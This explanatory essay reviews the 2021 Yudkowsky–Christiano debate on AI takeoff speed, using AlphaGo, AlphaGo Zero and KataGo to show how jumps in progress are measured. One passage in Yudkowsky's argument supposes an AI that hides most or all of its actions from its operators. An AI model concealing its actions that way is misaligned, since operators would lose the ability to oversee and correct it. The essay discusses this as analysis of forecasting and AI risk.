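# AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and other machine-learning systems as evidence for or against sudden AI progress in the late-2021 MIRI debates

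## What was being debated in late 2021, and how to measure a jump

In autumn 2021, a group of AI researchers and forecasters argued on a private chat server about whether powerful artificial intelligence would arrive suddenly or gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go quickly from modest effects on the world to overwhelming power. Paul Christiano, who had left the AI company OpenAI that year and founded the Alignment Research Center, took the gradualist view that slightly weaker AI would already have large effects before powerful AI arrived.

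Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could observe the event in dispute, so both looked for evidence in the recent history of machine learning. They argued over AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures; GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator; Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that writes computer code; and EfficientZero, which learned Atari video games from very little play. Yudkowsky saw jumps where Christiano mostly saw ordinary progress, or jumps of a kind that would not recur once AI attracted heavy investment.

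How people should prepare depends on whether takeoff is slow or fast. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that in a slow takeoff, many actors get many chances to intervene, in the usual muddled way, and nobody has to get everything right in advance. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, and researchers need a theory of how to control the AI beforehand because they can't rely on trial and error.

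### The conversations

The chats took place on Discord between 5 September and 27 November 2021, according to the dates in MIRI's index of the series. Besides Yudkowsky and Christiano, the speakers listed in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* include Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the opening sessions, and Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, Beth Barnes and Rob Bensinger joined at various points.

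Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing how hard it would be to make AI safe. On 14 September, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano joined late that evening, and they argued past midnight. Cotra joined them on 20 and 21 September. Shulman then took up trend extrapolation and scaling laws (fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computation grows), and a looser group discussed technology forecasting until 2 October. Christiano and Yudkowsky ended their exchange in November by discussing EfficientZero and near-term predictions. Shah's conversation with Yudkowsky, also from November, ends the published series. MIRI released the logs between November 2021 and 28 February 2022, and its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of them and a public question session.

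These are chat logs, in which speakers guess at numbers and revise them within the hour. According to the preface to Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session, the editors fixed typos and moved some messages for clarity but did not change the substance. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report anything in the logs as his "main" argument, because he had tailored each answer to the person asking.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

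Christiano's essay defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In 2021 he put growth at 3 to 4% a year, which doubles output in about two decades. Doubling in four years needs roughly 19% a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff the economy would be growing several times faster than in 2021. Christiano stressed that AI matters sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest exist. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He replied that people who expect slow takeoffs usually think AI's large effects are further away from 2021, even if they also think those effects will come longer before superintelligence.

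The essay's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would already have changed the world because it would be nearly as good at producing growth or military power.

Christiano justifies the second step by arguing that people optimise for usefulness. He addresses the most awkward counterexample himself, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in brains came with an enormous change in what the species could do. He answers that evolution was never selecting apes for the ability to do science or run an economy. A quantity can jump suddenly when nobody is trying to improve it, but progress tends to be steadier when people are, and AI developers will be trying to improve usefulness.

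The rest of Christiano's argument is economic. If a developer could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half that sum, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. Someone would therefore have built the weaker system first. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that a field few people have worked in offers big, easy gains, but that once many well-funded teams are working on the problem, rivals have already taken those gains. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the critical period, so that no project could leap far ahead of the rest.

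Christiano accepted that jumps can happen. He considered nuclear weapons to be at the outer limit of what was plausible, a case where one country could spend enormously on a new technology and get a decisive advantage. He thought such cases were rare, and that they become rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky disputed the second step, arguing that a precursor with 95% of a later system's technology need not have even 10% of its impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or the cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

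He objected that a technique leads to its effects through several steps, and that a change at one step need not produce a change of similar size at the next. The first step is from techniques to performance. AlphaGo, he argued, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. Another step is from performance to effects. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a strong incentive to behave well, but that incentive disappears if it can hide everything, so a small gain in concealment could completely change its behavior. Law and custom also affect this step. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gets it to patients no sooner if approval takes most of a year.

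Yudkowsky also discussed feedback, in which an AI improves the process that produces AI. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations the reaction at 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its initial size, while the reaction at 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. A reactor just below the threshold is therefore a close precursor in design to one just above it, but its output is no guide to the other's.

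Yudkowsky thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance in reasoning that evolution was doing something different, so AI progress might be smooth. In Yudkowsky's view, the human case still showed that somewhere among possible designs, a small change brings a wide range of abilities at once. He also didn't expect world output to give any warning, and pictured it growing at about 5% a year until a sudden end.

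Yudkowsky's examples show that similar technology does not always have similar impact. He did not claim that they established how often this happens, whereas Christiano's claim was about frequency. Christiano also disowned the version of the gradualist view that Yudkowsky was attacking. He said he had no strong opinion on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology, but he expected an earlier system that could do practically the same thing, somewhat worse. So "precursor" could mean shared techniques, comparable performance or comparable effects, and a system can easily have a precursor in one sense but not in another.

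Christiano and Yudkowsky's views were closer than their tone suggests. In their conversation with Cotra on 20 and 21 September, both accepted that an AI able to improve itself to overwhelming power in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the slower system would come years earlier, and guessed that the time needed for such self-improvement might halve each year. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap between the two systems had to be even two years. Cotra suspected that Yudkowsky did not expect AI technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did, and that much of the disagreement was about how much difference the earlier systems would have made. Shah's summary in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* gave a different account of the disagreement. He expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to get gradually less shallow until they amounted to real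 planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between rules of thumb and planning.

### Why they argued over old systems

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet Yudkowsky on their disagreement, but they had trouble agreeing on terms. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about the final stage of AI progress, when it would be too late to collect on a bet, and he expected regulation to hide the economic effects of earlier progress. He declined to make specific predictions about the years in between, and felt he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

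In his essay, Christiano had asked believers in a fast takeoff which historical examples best fitted their story. Yudkowsky answered with humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, AlphaFold 2 and, with a question mark, the Transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3. Three of the six examples come from machine learning, and there is a stronger case that those three resemble future AI progress.

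Yudkowsky based his claim to a good track record on his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected smooth progress through many systems, each trained for its own domain. Yudkowsky told Ngo that developments since then had differed from Hanson's view even more than he had expected, because GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than he had predicted.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views were much more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020, so far as they implied anything about that period. He also objected to being told that people like him had been surprised, when nobody had written down what each view predicted. Settling who is right about any one system requires knowing how large the jump was and how probable a jump of that size was on each view.

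### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance much larger than the earlier trend on some stated measure would have predicted for that date. To find one, an analyst picks the measure, fits a line to the results before the event, reads off what the line predicts for the date of the event, and divides the excess by the old rate of progress. If the trend gains *r* points a year and predicts a score of *p* for the year in which a new system scores *s*, then

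years ahead of trend = (*s* − *p*) / *r*

The size of a jump is the number of extra years the old rate of progress would have needed to reach the same level. Unlike raw points, years allow a rough comparison between Go and protein folding.

The table describes an invented case in which programs read handwritten parish registers. It gives the share of words the best program reads correctly and how much its makers spent on it.

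| Year | Spending | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.1 million | 60% |
| 2012 | $0.2 million | 64% |
| 2014 | $0.4 million | 68% |
| 2016 | $0.8 million | 72% |
| 2018 | $1.6 million | 76% |
| 2020, on the old trend | $3.2 million | 80% |
| 2020, actual | $25.6 million | 92% |

Accuracy had been rising by 2 points a year. The 2020 system was 12 points above that trend, which put it six years ahead. The jump disappears when accuracy is plotted against spending instead of time. Each doubling of the budget had always added 4 points, and the new firm spent eight times the expected sum, so its three doublings account for all 12 points. Nothing about the technology surprised anyone who knew the budget. The trend over time broke because a rich firm decided to enter a field where only hobbyists had worked.

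Christiano read Go in much this way. He wrote that "pulling an AlphaGo" is what happens when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that it cannot happen again in a field where the large laboratories already spend all they can. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. He replied that money can pour into a field as a whole and still miss the area that matters, as spending on every kind of travelling machine missed the Wright brothers' work. On his account, heavy investment in a field protects against jumps only if it reaches the right area.

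Progress can also be measured by income. Suppose archives will pay only for a program that reads more than 95% of words, because below that a clerk has to check every line. The large jump in 2020 then earns nothing, while an ordinary gain of 4 points two years later, from 92% to 96%, immediately creates a market. This is the broken link between performance and effects that Yudkowsky described. A gradualist would answer that customers' needs are rarely so uniform, and that some archive with a small budget will buy the 80% program, which gives its makers a reason to design the product for that archive.

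Even on a single measure, the size of a jump also depends on which curve is used for the trend. A straight line through these scores reaches 100% in 2030 and can't continue past it, so an analyst might prefer to assume that the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year. A curve of that kind, drawn through the 2010 and 2018 figures, stays within one point of every score in between, so the past data don't show which curve is better. But it does not reach 92% until about 2035, which puts the same system fifteen years ahead of trend instead of six.

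Christiano used "stones", a unit taken from Go handicaps, to work out how far DeepMind's Go programs had run ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky's first concern was that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he had used dated from 2014, before the result. A measure that people tracked before the surprise deserves more trust than one chosen afterwards, whichever side uses it.

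World output, the measure in Christiano's definition, also has a weakness, because it can jump even if AI technology advances gradually. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI accelerates steadily but accounts for so little of total output that the total barely moves until AI is close to transforming everything. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this account.

### What a jump is evidence for

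In the September conversation, Christiano said he didn't understand how the Go results worked as evidence, "for what over what". The way to answer him is to use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. The observation favours one of the views only if this ratio differs from 1.

Suppose that, for a benchmark picked at random, the chance of an advance more than five years ahead of trend within the decade is 30% on the jumpy view and 10% on the gradualist view. One such jump has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the jumpy view, so a reader who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1. This does not refute gradualism, since a jump had a 10% chance on that view too. A benchmark that stays on trend favours gradualism, but only by 9 to 7, or about 1.3, because that outcome has a 90% chance on the gradualist view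 and 70% on the jumpy one. If the benchmarks are independent, five that stay on trend outweigh one jump.

Some striking observations have a likelihood ratio near 1 because both sides expected them. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff people would be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it, and Christiano expected earlier systems too. The existence of AlphaGo's predecessors in the research literature therefore doesn't favor either side, and it is more useful to ask how well they played. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's position on Codex amounted to "who knows, could be anything". A forecaster who spreads probability over every outcome loses a little credibility each time the unsurprising one happens, relative to a forecaster who thought it more likely.

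Yudkowsky sometimes noted evidence against his own view. In October, in his closing exchange with Christiano, he called one new result "an iota of evidence" for the other side. But the systems on his September list were chosen because they had startled people. Christiano pointed to translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where he saw a long slog and no big jumps. A tally that counts each surprise like AlphaGo as 3-to-1 evidence for sudden progress, but omits the slow advances that are 9-to-7 evidence for gradual progress, will favour the sudden view whichever view is true.

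## AlphaGo and the trend in computer Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Stronger amateurs hold grades called dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. When amateurs of different grades play, the weaker one usually gets a free stone at the start for each grade between them, so players also measure strength in stones.

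Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Scott Alexander, in his summary of the debate for Astral Codex Ten, accepted that it was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's conversation of 14 September 2021, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was significantly overestimating the break in trend, and that jumps of this kind are "more like a few years". A week later he calculated a figure for AlphaGo, and over several corrections his estimate of the jump grew from five years to about ten.

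### How AlphaGo worked

A program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can do this. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays out thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position, counts which moves lead to wins, and spends more and more of its effort on those moves. Programs using this method had reached strong amateur level.

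*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind then had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

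The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, which it mostly memorised. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could match a position to a game it had memorised instead of evaluating it. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind fixed this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and training the network on only one position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both training positions and new ones.

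During a game, the search combines the two networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree of possible continuations, at every step choosing the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that a good human would consider and shifts towards those that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game, and updates every move along the path with that average. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has visited most.

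Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo contained little new technology fits its design fairly well. Its networks were of a type already common in image recognition, and other Go programmers already used tree search and policies trained on human moves. The newest part was a value network that could judge positions well. Earlier programs had judged positions by adding up simple features, and many researchers thought the game too complex for anything better.

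AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. DeepMind then gave the opponents four free stones, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version running across many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result quiet until its paper on AlphaGo appeared in January 2016. That March, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1.

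### What AlphaGo Zero changed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explained that it has a single network, which gives both the move probabilities *p* and a forecast of the winner *v*, and that it does without the fast playouts. In every position of a practice game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, so DeepMind used the search as the teacher. Training adjusts the network to reduce

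(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast *v* towards the actual result *z*, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's probabilities **π**, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. After three days it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's neural-network chips against the older program's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master was an intermediate version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

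Silver and colleagues also found that switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, improved AlphaGo by over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Christiano put the old rate of progress at around 200 points a year, so these two changes, which take a few lines to describe, equaled about six years of progress at that rate. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's point that a small change in technique can greatly improve performance. But the gains depended on the rest of DeepMind's system. Another researcher tried residual networks in Go at about the same time, using only human games and no value output, and reached amateur dan level.

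AlphaGo Zero's rating climbed smoothly within a single training run, but it passed through the whole range of human ability in less than two days. Christiano agreed that AI improving AI would happen extremely fast if it turned out to be like this, but he expected heavy investment in AI research to make that unlikely.

### Christiano's estimate

On the Elo scale, the difference between two ratings determines the expected score. A player rated *d* points above the opponent should win a share of games equal to

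1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 230 points higher than an opponent wins about 79% of the time. DeepMind treated 230 points as roughly one amateur dan, or one stone.

In his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best of them played at 4 to 5 dan amateur in 2012. He read DeepMind's graph as showing that the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. This matched the trend, and he attributed one of those stones to running the program on more hardware. He thought the best humans were only a stone or two above that level, so he did not count beating them as a big discontinuity.

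But AlphaGo went on improving after it beat the best humans. Christiano credited a later version with about 8 more stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He thought computation explained about 3 of these and suggested that the system was six years ahead of schedule, or five years ahead of its nearest competition. He and Yudkowsky called this version AlphaZero, but the graph Christiano cited is from the AlphaGo Zero paper. *Truth from Zero* (2017) explains that AlphaZero is a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi.

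Yudkowsky found the 8 stones very surprising, and Christiano did the calculation again in Elo points:

- The old rate of progress was about 200 points a year.
- DeepMind put the later system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate.
- Only about five years had passed, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule.
- Extra hardware during play accounted for at least 2 of those years.
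- Ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, which called for a further deduction.

This left him with 7 to 9 years. In a note added later, he settled on "probably 10 years ahead" and acknowledged that this was a lot more than five. He also admitted that he had understated how much AlphaGo had to improve to reach Lee Sedol's level.

The same method applies to each version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues rated. If AlphaGo Zero was 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, that program's rating was about 1,985. The last column gives the number of calendar years from 2012, with nothing subtracted.

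| Version | Date | Elo | Points above 2012 | Years of progress at 200 a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,159 | 5.8 | about 3 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,754 | 8.8 | about 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,873 | 14.4 | about 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,200 | 16.0 | 11 |

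More than half of the lead came after the match with Lee Sedol, when most of the public excitement was over. The jump is therefore smaller when measured by how early computers beat the best human than by how good the programs had become by the end of 2017.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. Christiano used 200 points a year, but one stone a year at 230 points per stone is 230. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero represents about 14 years of progress, and its lead before deductions is nine years instead of 11.

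Christiano's deduction for hardware seems reasonable for the machines that AlphaGo used during play. The distributed version had 22 times as many graphics processors as the single machine and won 77% of the games between them, which corresponds to about 210 points, or one year of the old trend. But AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more training computation than the trend among AI systems of their time would have suggested, and his two-year deduction covers only play. It is therefore too small for estimating how much of the jump came from better ideas, with money held constant.

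The self-play problem is harder to quantify. A program trained by playing itself may become especially good at beating closely related programs. Silver and colleagues included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. But those games connect only the two earlier versions to human players, and the top 1,446 points of the scale are based on games between programs, most of them closely related. Even a 100–0 score is weak evidence of the size of a large gap, because a player with a lead of about 600 points, or a 97% chance of winning each game, would win 100 in a row one time in twenty. If half of those 1,446 points were an artefact, AlphaGo Zero's lead would fall from 11 years to about seven.

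AlphaGo Zero's rating is more than 1,500 points above the best humans. A contributor to a 2018 forum thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, calculated that it should be able to give the top human a handicap of about nine stones, but thought even half that number was a stretch. Yudkowsky similarly would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol at a nine-stone handicap. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, regardless of what handicap would make for an even game. He had agreed with Yudkowsky in the earlier conversation that Elo is extremely problematic so far above human level.

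There is also some disagreement about what a straight line on an Elo graph means. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) treated Elo as the natural measure of skill, and reported that some readers objected that a steady gain in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, as *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) explains. AlphaGo's measured lead is therefore the same whether an analyst extends a straight line in Elo or an exponential in odds, since they are the same curve. A straight line drawn through the odds would fall far below the old programs' later results and make ordinary progress look like a series of jumps.

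### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The one-stone-a-year trend was on record before AlphaGo existed, so Yudkowsky's worry about a measure chosen in hindsight does not apply to it. But he also doubted the starting point, and wondered whether programs had really reached 5 dan in 2012 or had done so only under favourable conditions such as fast games. It seemed to him that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional was "a HELL of a leap" for four years.

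He also argued that nobody had announced the result in advance. He did not recall the AI field saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat professionals and then the world champion. DeepMind's paper supports him, since Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Bostrom used a gradualist's method before the event, and his estimate was about eight years too late.

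Another piece of Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker. He remembered that superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions, gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He said he hadn't disagreed at the time, although he became nervous as the match approached and suggested to a friend that they buy their way out of a bet on it. But readers later found public records showing that on the eve of the match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance of winning. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind, but these two groups of forecasters considered AlphaGo the favorite.

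By then they knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Yudkowsky said in the conversation that most of his surprise came from the news that a program had beaten a professional at all, and relatively little from the Lee Sedol match. On the day of that announcement, he wrote on Facebook that it was a sign that little time might remain before powerful AI, which he did not think was true of Deep Blue's victory in chess or the appearance of robotic cars. So the surprise dates mainly from January 2016, when AlphaGo was only about three years ahead of trend, according to the table above.

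Christiano replied that AlphaGo was quite easy to see coming after a December 2014 paper by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver. They trained a 12-layer network on expert games and had it choose moves without search. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time and beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97% of games. Anyone who read the paper could guess that combining such a network with tree search would give a much stronger program.

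The paper was a precursor to AlphaGo in technique but much less so in performance, since programs with tree search could still beat the system it described. All four of its authors later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. It therefore gave outsiders about a year's warning of what DeepMind might do, but it does not show that a rival was close behind.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record as predicting AlphaGo at the time. Christiano said he would have to search his old comments for Go, and the discussion moved on before he answered. Yudkowsky said such a prediction would be "actually impressive" and would persuade him that AI was more regular than it had been in his experience. Without such a prediction, the Maddison paper shows that a careful reader could have predicted AlphaGo, but not whether gradualists in general did.

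### Lone programmers and a large laboratory

Christiano's main explanation was that hardly anyone had been trying. Zen, one of the strongest earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer. Christiano said the AlphaGo prototype involved much more engineering than any previous attempt to play Go. To predict AlphaGo Zero, he would have wanted to know how Elo depends on research spending. He guessed that most reasonable formulas for this would have been roughly right, but he did not produce one.

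computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* gives some support to this. It lists several reasons for the improvement in Go programs, among them the new form of tree search introduced in 2006, neural networks from late 2014, cheap access to large numbers of processors, and money from large corporations, which began in early 2016 or privately somewhat earlier. Three of these changes arrived within about two years of each other, so the graph alone cannot separate the effect of neural networks from the effect of money.

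Programs from outside DeepMind offer a partial test, because their developers could adopt the published methods without DeepMind's budget. computer-go.info records that in July 2016 Zen gave two stones to 6-dan amateurs and won, and that it beat a 9-dan professional who had given it two stones. Facebook's DarkForest lost to professionals at two and three stones that summer. If the best programs were at 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and Zen was at about 8 dan in 2016, the field outside DeepMind had gained three or four stones in four years, which is close to the old trend. These are single games, which a program can win or lose by luck, but they suggest that the break happened at DeepMind and not across computer Go as a whole.

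Yudkowsky could use this too, since he expects one group to pull far ahead of everyone else with powerful AI. Facebook is one of the richest companies in the world, but it put few people on Go, so its presence did not make the field crowded. The DarkForest paper has two authors, while the AlphaGo paper has twenty. The result depended on how much effort went into Go itself, which is consistent with both men's accounts. Christiano claims that no valuable part of AI will be so neglected by the time it becomes dangerous. Go can't confirm or refute this, because a better Go program was worth very little money.

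A neglected field is still hard to recognise in advance. Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend about to break, and that betting on his view would have meant betting on many trends. Christiano's theory does better in principle, since it implies looking for fields that a large laboratory has just entered. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so an investor following that rule would have included Go among the candidates.

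### Other measurements of the jump

The trend Christiano used comes from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for MIRI. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. She also found that each doubling of hardware added less than the one before, and that hardware could account for about half of the progress. MIRI's release note for the report gives a similar share for chess. Because the trend of 200 points a year already includes ordinary growth in computing power, only the gain from hardware beyond that growth should be subtracted from AlphaGo's lead.

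Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, published an analysis in early 2016, before AlphaGo Zero existed. He argued that Crazy Stone and the distributed AlphaGo represented two different states of the art, the first achieved by a small team with modest computing power and the second by more than a dozen of the best AI researchers with a huge amount. He also pointed out that AlphaGo's strength varied very widely with hardware alone. He allowed that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but said it wasn't obvious whether it departed from a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware, because hardly anyone had tried to model such a trend. His "few years" agrees with the roughly three in the table for the Fan Hui version, the only one he had ratings for.

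AI Impacts, a project that Grace helped to found, studies the history of technology for clues about AI. It estimated that Go programs took more than thirty years, ending in 2017, to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. This counts against any general rule that AI passes quickly through the human range, but it is compatible with a very fast finish. In the table, AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between the two famous matches, as much as earlier programs had gained in three years.

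Handicap games against professionals give another estimate, one that doesn't depend on Elo. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with four stones in 2013. If programs gained one stone a year, they would have drawn level with such opponents in 2016 or 2017, about when AlphaGo did. But Takemiya and Ishida were both over sixty and well below Lee Sedol's level. Extending the old Elo trend from 2012 gives about 2020 or 2021 as the date when programs would have matched the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and Bostrom's estimate was about 2024. So AlphaGo beat the best human between zero and eight years early, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much stronger the best humans were than the programs of 2012.

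DeepMind's handicap games provide a check on the lower Elo figures. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the games, nearly the win rate expected from a further one-dan advantage. That makes it about five stones stronger, in line with the 4 to 5 that Christiano read off the graph. The Elo scale therefore seems sound up to about Fan Hui's level, and the doubts apply mainly to the later versions, which account for most of the ten years.

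### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, within days of its announcement. In a post called "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky stressed that DeepMind had made the program stronger by simplifying it and discarding everything people had learned about Go over centuries. He counted this as evidence against Hanson's expectation, in their 2008 debate, of many specialised systems, because a single group with a simple, general method had beaten a program full of human knowledge.

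Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that do better than people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that these have not brought anyone close to a machine with general human abilities. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind and doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to it. In his experience with software, people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part.

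Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how complicated a general AI would have to be, which bears only indirectly on the size of jumps. If one simple method provides most of the capability, whoever finds it could pull ahead quickly, whereas if a general AI needs hundreds of parts, progress will probably be spread over many groups and years. AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple method was enough for Go, where the rules are known exactly and a program can easily play itself millions of times. Hanson could accept this without changing his view of tasks that lack those features. In 2021 Yudkowsky still thought that AlphaGo Zero might have been the larger accomplishment in an important sense, because it marked the end of game programming in general, but he said that the first AlphaGo had been the bigger shock.

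### KataGo and the limits of Elo

DeepMind's advantage in Go did not last long after it published its methods. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed eight times less computation to reach the same level. In 2019 David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, reported that KataGo, an open-source program trained by a modified version of the AlphaZero method, used 50 times less computation than comparable programs. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had needed thousands of them for two weeks.

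This fits Christiano's account of what follows a jump. The first system to reach a new level was expensive and inefficient, and within two years an individual with a modest budget could match it. This pattern is less reassuring if the first system is the dangerous one, since two years is a long time for one group to have the only system at that level.

KataGo also provided the best evidence about what Elo ratings leave out. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it plays Go poorly enough for amateurs to beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late and loses the whole group. The trick also works on other strong Go programs, and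 people can learn it. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker's 97% score would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the attacker would have to be higher still, but KataGo normally beats every human by a huge margin. Elo ratings represent strength as a single number, so a player who beats a strong opponent must be stronger. This is close to true among people and ordinary Go programs, but it fails when someone searches for a particular weakness.

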